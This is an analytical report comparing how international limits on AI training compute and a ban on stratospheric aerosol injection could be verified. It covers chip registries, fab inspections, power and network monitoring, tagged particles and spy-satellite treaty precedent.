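Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the limit at which a policy stops working. A policy that reliably catches violations needing 100,000 chips may fail when 1,000 are enough. As the computing needed for a dangerous model falls, governments have to lower their limit, and eventually it falls below the breaking point of at least one policy.

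The table shows how quickly this could happen. It starts with a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train, the highest limit in the proposals, and assumes that the compute needed to train it falls by a factor of three each year. It also assumes that the violator's H100s run at 40% of peak speed and have to finish within a year.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100s needed | Detection from outside if nobody hides the site |
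|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 79,000 | Likely |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 26,000 | Mostly possible |
| 2 | 10^26 | 8,800 | Near the breaking point for satellites |
| 3 | 4 × 10^25 | 2,900 | Much harder |
| 6 | 10^24 | 110 | Infeasible from images or power use |

In this example, satellites could help verify the limit for only about two years. The dates depend on how fast the requirement falls and on how long a violator is willing to wait.

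SAI also has breaking points, and the one for solar occultation is roughly 0.1 to 1 Tg S per year. But the size of a harmful program does not fall toward that figure over time, because research does not increase the cooling from a tonne of sulfur the way it improves algorithms. An operator might find a more efficient particle and need fewer tonnes, but solar occultation would still detect the dimming.

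Koopmanschap and Barten apply the concept to three tasks: ensuring that registered chips are used within the rules, ensuring that new chips are registered, and finding chips that are already hidden. They conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first. Monitoring registered chips would not fail at any particular cluster size, because inspectors would check each chip and could cut its power if in doubt. New chips come from a few factories, which governments could watch or, as a last resort, shut down.

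That optimism about registered and new chips depends on some large assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten assume the proposed monitoring is technically sufficient and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They also leave out consumer chips, which Scher and colleagues expect to become a problem if the computing requirement keeps falling. Even if a policy has no point at which it stops working, it becomes more burdensome as more people become able to break the agreement.

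Still, if governments registered every new AI chip at the factory, inspectors would have an easier search for hidden ones. Nobody could add to a hidden stock after the agreement began, so inspectors would have to look only for chips made earlier, which wear out and become outdated.

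## Tracking AI chips compared with tracking sulfur and aircraft

Registering new chips at the factory lets inspectors count the inputs a violator would need instead of looking for signs of the violation. A data center that looks like a hospital from above still contains chips that somebody made and sold, and a stratospheric aerosol injection program needs particles and aircraft. Counting is most useful when an input comes from few suppliers and has few lawful uses. The count must also be accurate enough that the inputs inspectors miss are too few for a violation.

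### From lithography machine to data center

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than data centers partly because most data centers have little to do with AI. In 2024, more than 80% of data center electricity went to uses other than AI. Some data centers also house classified government networks, which states would be reluctant to open to foreign inspectors. AI chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories.

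A factory, or fab, makes processors by using a lithography machine to print circuits onto a silicon wafer. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Other fabs make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply the processor with data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the memory on a common base. Once the chips have been tested, manufacturers build them into servers for data centers.

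The table shows the companies that Koopmanschap and Barten identify at each step and what a registry could record. These records build on two proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) calls for a global registry of production volumes, chip specifications and sales, along with tracking of critical manufacturing tools. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of owners and locations.

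| Step | Companies | What a registry could record |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | Each machine, its buyer and its location |
| Fabrication of processors | TSMC (Taiwan) for almost all advanced ones | Wafers processed, working processors and rejects |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Stacks produced and delivered to each packaging plant |
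| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Processors and memory received, finished chips with their identities |
| Installation | Many server makers and data center owners | Owner, location and every later sale or move |

A fab could divert working processors by reporting them as defective, because some of the processors on every wafer fail and outsiders don't know how many. Suppose a fab handles 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 processors. If 39 per wafer work but the fab reports only 36, it can divert 30,000 processors a month. Inspectors would therefore have to count the rejects and watch them being destroyed.

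The other steps in chip production provide a cross-check. An H100 uses five stacks of memory, so 30,000 similar processors would need 150,000 stacks from one of three companies. The processors would also need packaging, where TSMC has no competitor of comparable scale or yield. A violator would have to falsify records at all of these steps. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin monitoring fabs in less than a year, using cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits.

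Once a chip leaves the packaging plant, more companies become involved and the registry has to follow individual chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes doing this in stages under a "Secure Chips Agreement". First, each advanced chip would get a unique identity, and producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Later stages would add documented custody and random audits, then features built into the chips, such as location checks.

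Scher and Thiergart suggest identifying a chip by a secret digital key inside it, or by tiny physical irregularities that nobody can reproduce, because a cheater could copy an ordinary serial number onto another chip. The key could also help locate the chip. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its answer with the key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 km away. A cheater could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but could not speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

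This method fails if someone extracts the key and uses another device to answer from the declared location. Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether existing chips could withstand such an attack by a state. Until more secure chips are available, inspectors would have to visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any.

### Chips that a registry would miss

A registry of new chips would not cover the 20.2 million existing AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. Owners would have to declare those, and inspectors could compare the declarations with sales records. But inspectors could account for 99.9% of existing chips and still miss enough for two clusters of 10,000 chips, each of which could reach 10^24 FLOP in a few days.

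Hidden chips wear out, but better algorithms could more than make up for the losses. If a tenth of a hidden stock of 100,000 chips failed each year, about 59,000 would be left after five years. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, those remaining chips could do as much as 14 million chips running today's algorithms. Waiting for hidden chips to fail would therefore be a poor strategy unless the agreement also slowed algorithm research.

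Even chips that were in the registry from the start can be smuggled. A company could buy chips lawfully, secretly resell some of them and keep reporting them as its own. Random audits work well against large diversions. If 1% of a company's chips are missing, inspectors who ask to see 300 at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing chips. If only 0.1% are missing, they have to check about 3,000 for the same chance. For an owner of 100,000 chips, 0.1% is 100 chips, about enough to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP within a year.

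Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that stealing chips in transit becomes easier when a violator needs fewer of them. Seven of the eight proposals they reviewed include a registry of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade, without which a registry would mostly track the chips of honest owners.

The third gap is production outside the regime, above all in China. Chinese fabs already make AI chips for Huawei with older lithography machines, so ASML's monopoly on EUV machines doesn't give outsiders control over all production. A violator doesn't need the best chips. The chips at Huawei's Horinger campus, running at half their peak speed, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

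If China joined an agreement, foreign inspectors would need access to its fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any fab that inspectors cannot track, but this requires the cooperation of the government that controls the fab. If China stayed out, other countries could refuse to sell it chips and manufacturing equipment, which could slow its production but wouldn't let them count the chips it made.

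A secret fab is less of a concern for now. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a fab that makes frontier AI chips too large and complex to hide. That could change if simpler chips were enough for dangerous training, but even then, they argue, the fab would be easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

Some chips would also fall outside the definition of an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart use the criteria in American export controls, which consider a chip's performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the maker markets it for data centers. These criteria leave out many chips made for video games. If better distributed training methods let large numbers of gaming chips work together, a registry of AI chips would miss them.

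### Sulfur

The world produces roughly 80 million tonnes of sulfur a year, mostly as a by-product of refining oil and gas. Most of it becomes sulfuric acid, whose largest use is making fertilizer. Reaching Parson and Keith's limit would take about 33,000 tonnes, or 0.04% of world production. An operator could buy that much without attracting attention, and a country with its own refineries wouldn't have to buy any.

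Cooling the planet by 1°C would take 4 to 8 million tonnes of sulfur, or 5–10% of world production. Traders would probably notice a new buyer of that size, but the resulting aerosol layer would be unmistakable even if they didn't.

More accurate trade statistics would not solve the problem, because buying sulfur is legal and only using it for geoengineering would violate the ban. Inspectors would have to follow shipments to fertilizer plants, metal works and chemical factories worldwide to confirm that none went to an airfield. They would also have to track SO2, hydrogen sulfide and sulfuric acid, since an operator could release any of them.

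Some alternatives to sulfur would be easier to track. The candidates include titania, cubic zirconia and diamond, and many of them are not particularly abundant, according to the aerosol scientist Miranda Hack in Columbia University's State of the Planet (2025). A sudden demand for thousands of tonnes of diamond dust would be hard to explain. But an operator who wanted to avoid attention could use sulfur or calcite.

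### Aircraft for high-altitude injection

Aircraft are a much better control point than sulfur if the program has to reach an altitude of about 20 km. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) examines who could supply the aircraft for a program in the tropics and subtropics that cools the planet by 1°C by 2050. The program would inject between 1 and 10 Tg of sulfur per year, which implies a fleet of just under a hundred to several hundred aircraft, with more than twice as many engines. The aircraft would have to carry heavy loads with engines that keep burning fuel in very thin air, which no existing aircraft can do.

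Only a few established companies could design and build such aircraft. Horton and colleagues use the locations of these companies to identify ten capable states: the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. Six already have access to airbases at suitable latitudes in both hemispheres, and India may be close enough to the equator not to need foreign bases.

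The list is arguably too generous, because it combines countries that make airframes with countries that make engines. Horton and colleagues name leading manufacturers of both only in the United States, France, Germany, Russia and China. They list Canada, India and Brazil only for airframes, and the United Kingdom and Japan only for engines. The last five might have to import major parts, which would give outsiders another chance to notice the program.

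Horton and colleagues also argue that aerospace companies depend too heavily on their governments to build such a fleet against government wishes. A billionaire therefore could not order one in secret. But for the same reason, a government that wanted to violate a ban could expect its own manufacturers to cooperate. A register of aircraft would do more to stop private operators and smaller states than to stop the United States or China.

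The long preparation partly makes up for this weakness. Smith (2024) estimates that reaching the intended cooling would take about two decades from a funded decision, mostly because someone would have to develop and certify the aircraft and then build hundreds of them. Outsiders could look for the development program, the test flights and the production line years before any sulfur reached the stratosphere, and so earlier than air monitoring could warn them.

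### Existing jets at high latitudes

Horton and colleagues stress that their conclusion applies only to this large, rapid program, which they consider unwise, and that more countries might be able to start a smaller one. Research on injections at high latitudes, where the stratosphere begins lower, suggests that many countries could do so. Duffey notes in the essay *SAI* (2026) that many modern large jets, such as the Boeing 777, are certified to fly at up to about 13 km.

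Such low injections cool less per tonne. In 2025, Duffey and colleagues found in one climate model that injecting at 13 km and 60° north and south, during part of the year, produced 35% as much forcing per tonne as injecting at 20 km in the subtropics. A later comparison of three models, *The global climate response to High-Latitude Low-Altitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection (HiLLA-SAI)* (Duffey, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller difference. In its simulations, releasing 12 million tonnes of SO2 a year at the same height and latitudes cooled the planet by about 0.6°C. The cooling per tonne was 40–53% of that from injections at 21 km in the tropics and subtropics. Raising the injections to 15 km increased the figure to 63–70%.

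The 35% figure refers to forcing, while the later figures refer to temperature. A given forcing changes global temperature more when it acts near the poles, partly because it affects snow and ice there. But both studies indicate that existing jets could cause substantial cooling.

The number of aircraft would be modest. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* describes a program in the Arctic that would release 2 million tonnes of SO2 a year from modified airliners and cool the planet by 0.1°C. If each flight carried 100 tonnes, this would take 20,000 flights, or about 164 a day over a four-month season. If each aircraft flew three times a day, 55 would be enough. Duffey and colleagues' program of 12 million tonnes, split between the hemispheres, would need about 165, since the same aircraft could serve both hemispheres' seasons.

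Airlines operate thousands of wide-body jets, so ownership records alone would not reveal a fleet of 55. Inspectors would have to look for modifications, such as the tanks, nozzles and plumbing that SRM360 mentions, but some firefighting and refueling aircraft have similar equipment.

Sources disagree about how much warning the preparations would give. SRM360 expects them to take at least a decade because an operator would have to build airbases as well as modify aircraft. Duffey argues that using existing jets would avoid the decade or so needed to develop new ones. Both can be right if an operator could start small from existing airports and add bases later. The early phase would then begin with little warning, but it would cause little cooling.

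### Which ban gains more from counting inputs

Counting inputs would help verify a limit on AI training more than a ban on SAI. A registry can cover individual chips, including those in data centers below about 10 MW, where remote sensing becomes unreliable. No country makes the EUV machines, the advanced processors and the memory all by itself, so a state that wanted the best chips would have to deceive foreign suppliers as well as inspectors. By contrast, the United States and China could each build high-altitude aircraft at home.

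Large SAI programs can already be detected from their aerosol layer, and a register of high-altitude aircraft would add years of warning. The register would not help much with small or regional programs that use existing jets, which are the hardest to detect from the air.

A single missed violation would still matter more in the AI regime. An SAI operator has to obtain and deliver new sulfur every year, so inspectors who miss one year's shipments have another chance the next year. A chip works for years, so a violator has to evade the registry only once to use it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats proving that nobody has hidden chips separately from checking the declared ones. A registry makes that proof manageable for future chips but hardly easier for existing ones.

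The starting date therefore matters much more for AI. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart put the world's stock of high-performance AI chips in the low millions. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten put it at 20.2 million. The two counts may use different definitions, but the number of chips made before any agreement has clearly grown severalfold. Every year without a registry adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to trace. SAI monitoring could begin in any year without such a backlog, because the sulfur from earlier injections soon falls out of the stratosphere.

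## Telling a violation from a permitted activity

With a perfect chip registry, inspectors would know the owner and address of every data center, but they still might not know whether one of them was training a banned model or answering customers' questions. With SAI, inspectors could detect the effect, because an aerosol layer dims the sun whatever its origin, but they would have to work out whether people caused the layer and, if so, who.

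### Natural and artificial aerosol

Volcanoes are the most likely source of confusion, because they release the same gas an SAI operator would, and it turns into the same droplets of sulfuric acid. But an eruption comes from a known mountain, lasts hours or days, registers on seismometers and usually throws up ash. The layer it leaves fades over a year or two, whereas an SAI operator would have to release sulfur month after month, which would keep the layer thick.

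Wildfire smoke is easier to recognize. It is mostly organic material with some soot, and instruments that analyze particles can distinguish it from sulfuric acid. The soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, so a smoke cloud can keep rising for weeks after it leaves the fire.

An operator could try to hide a program behind a volcanic eruption. Estimates of the SO2 from Mount Pinatubo differ by 5 million tonnes, which contains 2.5 million tonnes of sulfur. That is more than the larger program simulated by Lange and colleagues would inject in a year, so an operator who began right after such an eruption might go unnoticed for a while. But eruptions of that size are rare, and the volcanic droplets would be gone within a few years while the operator's layer remained.

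### Tracing a layer to its source

Wind makes it hard to find out who released the particles. Yahav and colleagues assume an east–west wind of about 10 m per second in the lower stratosphere, which would carry particles 18,000 km in three weeks, almost halfway around the equator. If an analyst tracing the plume back over those three weeks misjudged the average wind by 1 m per second, the estimated release point would be off by 1,800 km. Within weeks to months, particles from separate sources mix so thoroughly that routine measurements of the layer cannot tell them apart.

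Analysts therefore have the best chance with a fresh plume. Scientists at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, have written an algorithm that works backward from an observed plume to its size and origin, according to *The U.S. is building an early warning system to detect geoengineering* (2024), published by NOAA, the American agency for weather and ocean science. They built and tested the algorithm with data from Pinatubo, a fairly easy case because the plume was enormous and its origin was already known.

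An aircraft could collect more evidence. NOAA has an instrument that detects SO2 at one part per trillion, and its scientists estimated they could fly it into a suspicious plume within three weeks. By then, perhaps half of the gas would have turned into droplets, and the plume could be far from where it started.

A program large enough to cool the planet would produce new plumes every day, giving analysts many chances to estimate where they came from. If the errors in tracing them were independent, averaging 100 estimates would reduce an error of 1,800 km to 180 km. That could narrow the search to a few airbases, which satellites could then watch for takeoffs. Analysts might never find out who made a single small release over the open ocean, since aircraft from several countries could have reached the spot.

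### Tagged particles

Yahav and colleagues propose marking the particles to make attribution easier. A manufacturer would add small amounts of harmless trace elements, or unusual proportions of their isotopes, to each batch. A laboratory that later collected a particle from the stratosphere could read the mark and look up who made and released that batch, however far the particle had drifted.

The proposal includes a second, secret mark to prevent forgery. The mark would come from the raw materials and equipment of a particular factory, or from markers added there, and only the coordinating authority and approved laboratories would know it. If someone copied another country's public tag, their material would still have the wrong secret mark.

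A large program would need a great many tags. Yahav and colleagues expect 10 million to 100 million batches of 1 to 10 tonnes each. With 20 markers, each present at one of ten levels, there are 10^20 possible tags. If a manufacturer assigned them at random to 10 million batches, the chance that any two batches shared a tag would be roughly

(10^7)² ÷ (2 × 10^20) = 0.0000005

or one in two million.

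Reading the tags would be harder than assigning them. Particles from different batches mix, so a laboratory that analyzed a whole sample at once would measure a blend of many tags. It would probably have to examine the particles one by one. A particle half a micrometer across weighs around 0.2 trillionths of a gram, and the markers would make up only a small part of that. Yahav and colleagues leave it to future trials to show that tags survive in the stratosphere and identify the right source.

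The larger limitation is that tagging works only for engineered solid particles. SO2 forms droplets only after its release, so a manufacturer cannot build a tag into them. Yahav and colleagues treat this as one of several reasons to prefer engineered particles to sulfur. Three of them work for Stardust, whose product their argument favors. A rule requiring tags would exclude sulfur, that product's cheapest competitor.

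Tags also identify the operators who cooperate. In an authorized program, they would show whether each state had released its agreed share. Under a complete ban, no particles would be authorized, and a cheater would have no reason to use tags, or could use sulfur instead. An untagged solid particle would suggest that someone had broken the ban, but it wouldn't show who. Yahav and colleagues acknowledge that for a small covert release, the evidence would narrow the list of suspects, and investigators would need intelligence or diplomacy to identify who was responsible.

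Tagging particles could be more useful under a ban that exempts research. If every licensed experiment had to use tagged particles, inspectors who found untagged ones could rule out the licensed researchers as the source. But Yahav and colleagues want two or three states to test the method by releasing tagged particles and trying to recover each other's, and the proposed Non-Use Agreement would prohibit that test.

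### What a known data center is computing

Attribution is easier for a data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring cloud companies and host governments to report any violation they could reasonably be expected to notice, which would help establish whether the owner, a customer or the government is to blame. Other states could treat a failure to report as a sign of complicity.

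Establishing what the chips are computing is harder, because the same chips can do training, inference and scientific work. Training also overlaps with inference, because developers now train models partly by having them generate many answers and learn from the ones that succeed.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) why such ambiguity makes agreements difficult. They classify technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how deeply they are integrated into a country's armed forces and civilian economy. Inspectors need more intrusive access to detect a violation when the uses are hard to distinguish, and that access reveals more about the country's other activities when the technology is deeply integrated. Agreement is least likely when both are true.

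AI chips have both military and civilian uses. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes computing power as much more dual-use than fissile material or DNA synthesis tools. A training ban separates large training runs from all other computing, rather than military from civilian work, but inspectors still have to choose between learning too little to detect a violation and learning enough to expose secrets. A sulfate layer thick enough to cool the planet has no other purpose, and inspectors can recognize it without seeing anyone's secrets.

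Researchers have proposed several ways to check what a known data center is doing.

| Method | What the verifier learns | Secrets at risk | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of all work done | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' time | Models, data and code, unless the owner submits only fingerprints of them | The basic cryptography is mature |
| Rerunning samples | Whether the owner described those samples honestly | Models, data and code, unless both sides trust the facility | Needs a special data center |
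| Measuring power | Whether the chips' activity resembles training | Possibly details of the model | Tested on single chips and in simulations |
| Recording outside network traffic | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Little, if the device works as designed | Designed but not built |
| Limiting network speed | That separate groups of chips cannot easily train together | Little | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
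| Security features on chips | A signed record of what each chip ran | Little, unless someone hacks the chip | Present on some chips, but not secure enough |
| Resident inspectors | How many chips there are, how they are connected and whether they are on | The layout and equipment of the site | Possible almost immediately |

### Declarations and reruns

Verification would start with the owner declaring what the chips had done. Inspectors would compare the declared work with the computing time available, a method that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. If inspectors could confirm enough of the declared work, too little computing time would remain for a violation.

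How much of the computing work inspectors must confirm depends on the limit. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed perform about 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors confirmed 90% of that work, the unconfirmed tenth would be enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the strictest limit in the proposals. Under the loosest limit of 10^27 FLOP, the same gap would hardly matter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals with activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s would perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in three months, six times the strictest limit, so the paper's methods are better suited to the looser limits.

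Declarations would include an AI company's models, training data and code, which are its most valuable secrets. The company can protect them by submitting only a hash of each file, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents. Nobody can work out the file from the hash, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash. The company may later have to produce the files, and any it had altered would not match the hashes it submitted.

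Inspectors can test a developer's declaration by repeating part of the training. Koopmanschap and Barten credit this idea to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals. Inspectors pick an interval at random, start from the copy saved at its beginning, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the copy saved at its end. If the developer had lied about the data or the amount of training, the two would not match.

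Inspectors would not have to repeat every calculation, because random samples work here as they do in audits of a chip registry. But repeated calculations do not always match exactly, partly because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, and a cheater might hide something in them.

A rerun also requires the actual model, data and code, which neither side would want to run on a computer that the other controlled. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a data center that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". An owner could also declare one job honestly and leave out another, so inspectors need independent evidence of how busy the chips were.

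### Power measurements

Power use is one source of such evidence. Experiments from the autumn of 2026 give more reason for optimism about it than Scher and Thiergart did in 2024, though none of the experiments involved a real data center full of chips.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power use drops briefly and distinctively when it updates the model's weights.

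Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, although each was new to it. In the fourth, they trained only a small add-on to the model and mixed that work with ordinary inference. The software caught this disguise 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time once they added a rule to detect the drop in power. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

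In those tests, the software learned from labeled examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded an H200 doing permitted work and set up software to flag anything that looked different, so inspectors would not have to anticipate every trick. The software detected all 188 episodes of training he hid among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

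If each chip raised a false alarm about once every nine hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. That would be too many if inspectors treated each chip separately. They could reduce the number by responding only when many chips raised an alarm together, since a large training run uses many chips at once.

Worse, the owner could tamper with the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the software stopped detecting one of the disguised training runs altogether. It gave no sign that anything was wrong, because it still raised no alarms during permitted work. Inspectors would have to control what the chips were doing during the recordings.

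Putting a probe on every chip would also be a large undertaking. A single meter for a whole building would be simpler, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested that idea on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. A large training run alternates between computing and pausing, about one cycle per second. Their software detects this rhythm and tracks it as it speeds up and slows down. If nobody tried to hide the run, the software found it in at least 96% of five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1%.

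Extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle was the only one of eight methods that hid the rhythm. The most effective version hid 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the software still detected 87% of such runs within a day. In small-scale tests, this method required 93% more computing to reach the same result. A state with plenty of chips might accept the extra computing.

These results depend on the rhythm reaching the meter. The simulation assumes that the building's electrical equipment passes the rhythm on unchanged, but the batteries and filters that Jensen and colleagues designed would remove much of it. Inspectors would therefore have to place their meter between that equipment and the chips.

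Kimpson and colleagues also warn that processing a large batch of documents with a finished model, or running some calculations unrelated to AI, could cause false alarms. The meter is more useful for deciding where to inspect than for establishing a violation.

Inspectors could also compare the total electricity used with the amount of computing declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that this reveals surprisingly little. The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the owner controls. An owner could run the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy saved on secret work. In the worst case, their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips could not exclude hidden computing equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity for the declared type of work. (It can exceed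 100% because secret work may use a faster number format.)

The bound became much tighter when the verifier had other information. With the strictest set of checks, which included rerunning the declared work under known operating conditions, hidden computing could not exceed 5.9% of capacity. For 10,000 H100s over 30 days, that would be about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still enough to break the strictest proposed limit but only 0.15% of the loosest.

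Detailed power measurements can reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover models' designs and weights, and even users' text. A slow meter for a whole building presumably reveals far less, which is another reason to prefer it where it is good enough.

### Network traffic

A violator usually wants to get the finished model out of the data center. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. It would hash all the data passing in both directions and give the verifier only the hashes. Later, the verifier could pick some of the hashes and require the owner to submit the original data to a secure facility, where computers would check whether the data matches the declared work.

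The owner could try to hide a model in legitimate traffic, for example in unused parts of data packets or in small variations in their timing. The device would overwrite the unused parts and change the timing. If a secret channel of one megabit per second remained, sending out a model with a trillion weights would still take about six months.

The two sides would not have to trust a common chip. Simple optical splitters would let the owner read a copy of everything the device sent to the verifier and confirm that it contained only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

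The device does not prevent secret training. An owner could train a banned model and keep it inside until the agreement collapsed, or carry it out on a portable drive if the guards were careless. Taps on the cables between chips would reveal more about the computing itself, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists analyzing that traffic as an open research problem.

Inspectors could limit the traffic instead of analyzing it, so they would not have to see any code. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the updates that chips exchange during ordinary training.

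This would stop thousands of chips from training a model together, at least with methods that exchange a lot of data, but it would not stop a single group of chips from training one alone. At 40% of peak speed, a group of 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, so the method suits a limit of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP much better than a limit of 10^24.

### Security features on chips

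Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved basic software. That software could log what a chip ran and sign the log with a secret key. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows to the other. Inspectors could use it to test a model without obtaining a copy.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have introduced or announced versions of confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, to test AI systems confidentially.

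Those partners had no reason to attack the hardware, but a state breaking a treaty would have one. The owner holds the chips and could measure their power use and timing to extract secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that confidential computing on AI chips needs more research and development before governments can rely on it to verify workloads.

The parties would also have to trust the manufacturer. Chips are so complex that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished one without destroying it, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*. China and the United States would each have reason to worry about hidden functions in the other's chips. New security features would take several years to spread, because companies would have to design and make the new chips and then replace much of the existing stock.

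### Inspectors on site

Inspections need no new technology and could begin almost immediately if the host country agreed, according to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work. But an inspector in a server hall cannot see what the chips are calculating, and a rack that is training a model looks and sounds much like one that is serving customers.

They are mainly useful for making the other checks reliable. They can make sure nobody bypasses a power meter, runs an unrecorded cable out of the building or hides training in the recordings of permitted work. They can also confirm that chips are switched off, which Koopmanschap and Barten propose as a last resort when other checks leave doubts. Cutting the power would stop a violation, but it would also stop hospitals, companies and governments from using the same data center for permitted work, so states would not want to do it often.

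### How soon verification could be ready

In a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but probably could within a few years with serious effort. This is one of the more optimistic conclusions in this literature. Their summary table lists "No" for an agreement implemented now and "Yes" after five years of work.

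They reach this conclusion despite four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many data centers with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of computing produces much more capable models.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to cover even that secret work.

Their plan combines several of the methods above. In each data center, confidential computing or new network devices would produce hashes of everything the chips did. The owner would submit the data behind the hashes to a neutral data center that the parties had built together, where agreed programs would check the data against the rules and only the verdict would leave the building. Harack and colleagues expect that engineers could develop the network devices much faster than new chips, perhaps in several months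 of focused work, but acknowledge many open questions about cost and installation at scale.

The assumptions make the finding more credible, because the plan does not depend on violators being clumsy or on AI progress slowing down. But they also enlarge the task. If developers can train efficiently across many sites, small data centers as well as large ones would need trusted equipment and continuous monitoring. "Within a few years" seems plausible for the few hundred largest sites, but much less plausible for the tens of thousands of small ones that a limit of 10^24 FLOP could bring under verification.

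The experiments of 2026 support the view that the technical problems are solvable, but the work is at an early stage. Kimpson's detector has monitored one chip running a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest current systems. Most of the five years of serious effort is also still ahead, since governments would have to pay for the neutral data center, agree on its design and let each other's engineers examine the equipment.

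Harack and colleagues are less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expect verification to remain limited even after five years. Drones are harder to inspect than data centers, which stay in one place and which their owners can keep away from military secrets. An inspector who examined a drone's software closely enough to verify a rule might also learn how to defeat the drone.

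## National technical means, shared monitoring and inspections

An inspector who examines a drone or a data center closely can learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. States avoid this problem when they can check one another from outside, using "national technical means." In arms control treaties, this deliberately vague term mainly meant spy satellites.

### How spy satellites entered treaty law

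The United States flew its first successful photographic spy satellite in August 1960 under the CORONA program, which searched large areas for missile sites. From 1963, GAMBIT satellites took detailed pictures of selected sites. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes how much American analysts came to trust this combination. In 1968 they stated that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year, because they were sure CORONA would have photographed any.

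Such confidence allowed the two countries to limit weapons without admitting inspectors. In May 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defenses against missiles, and an Interim Agreement on the missiles themselves. Article XII of the ABM Treaty, which appears in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), contains three rules:

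- Each side uses its own national technical means to check compliance, in keeping with international law.
- Neither side interferes with the other's.
- Neither side deliberately conceals things to impede them, though neither has to change its current construction practices.

The Interim Agreement, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints, has the same rules. The American physicist Garwin and the Soviet physicist Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent for accepting this kind of monitoring. The United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, so a ban on SAI or a limit on AI training would need its own version of Article XII.

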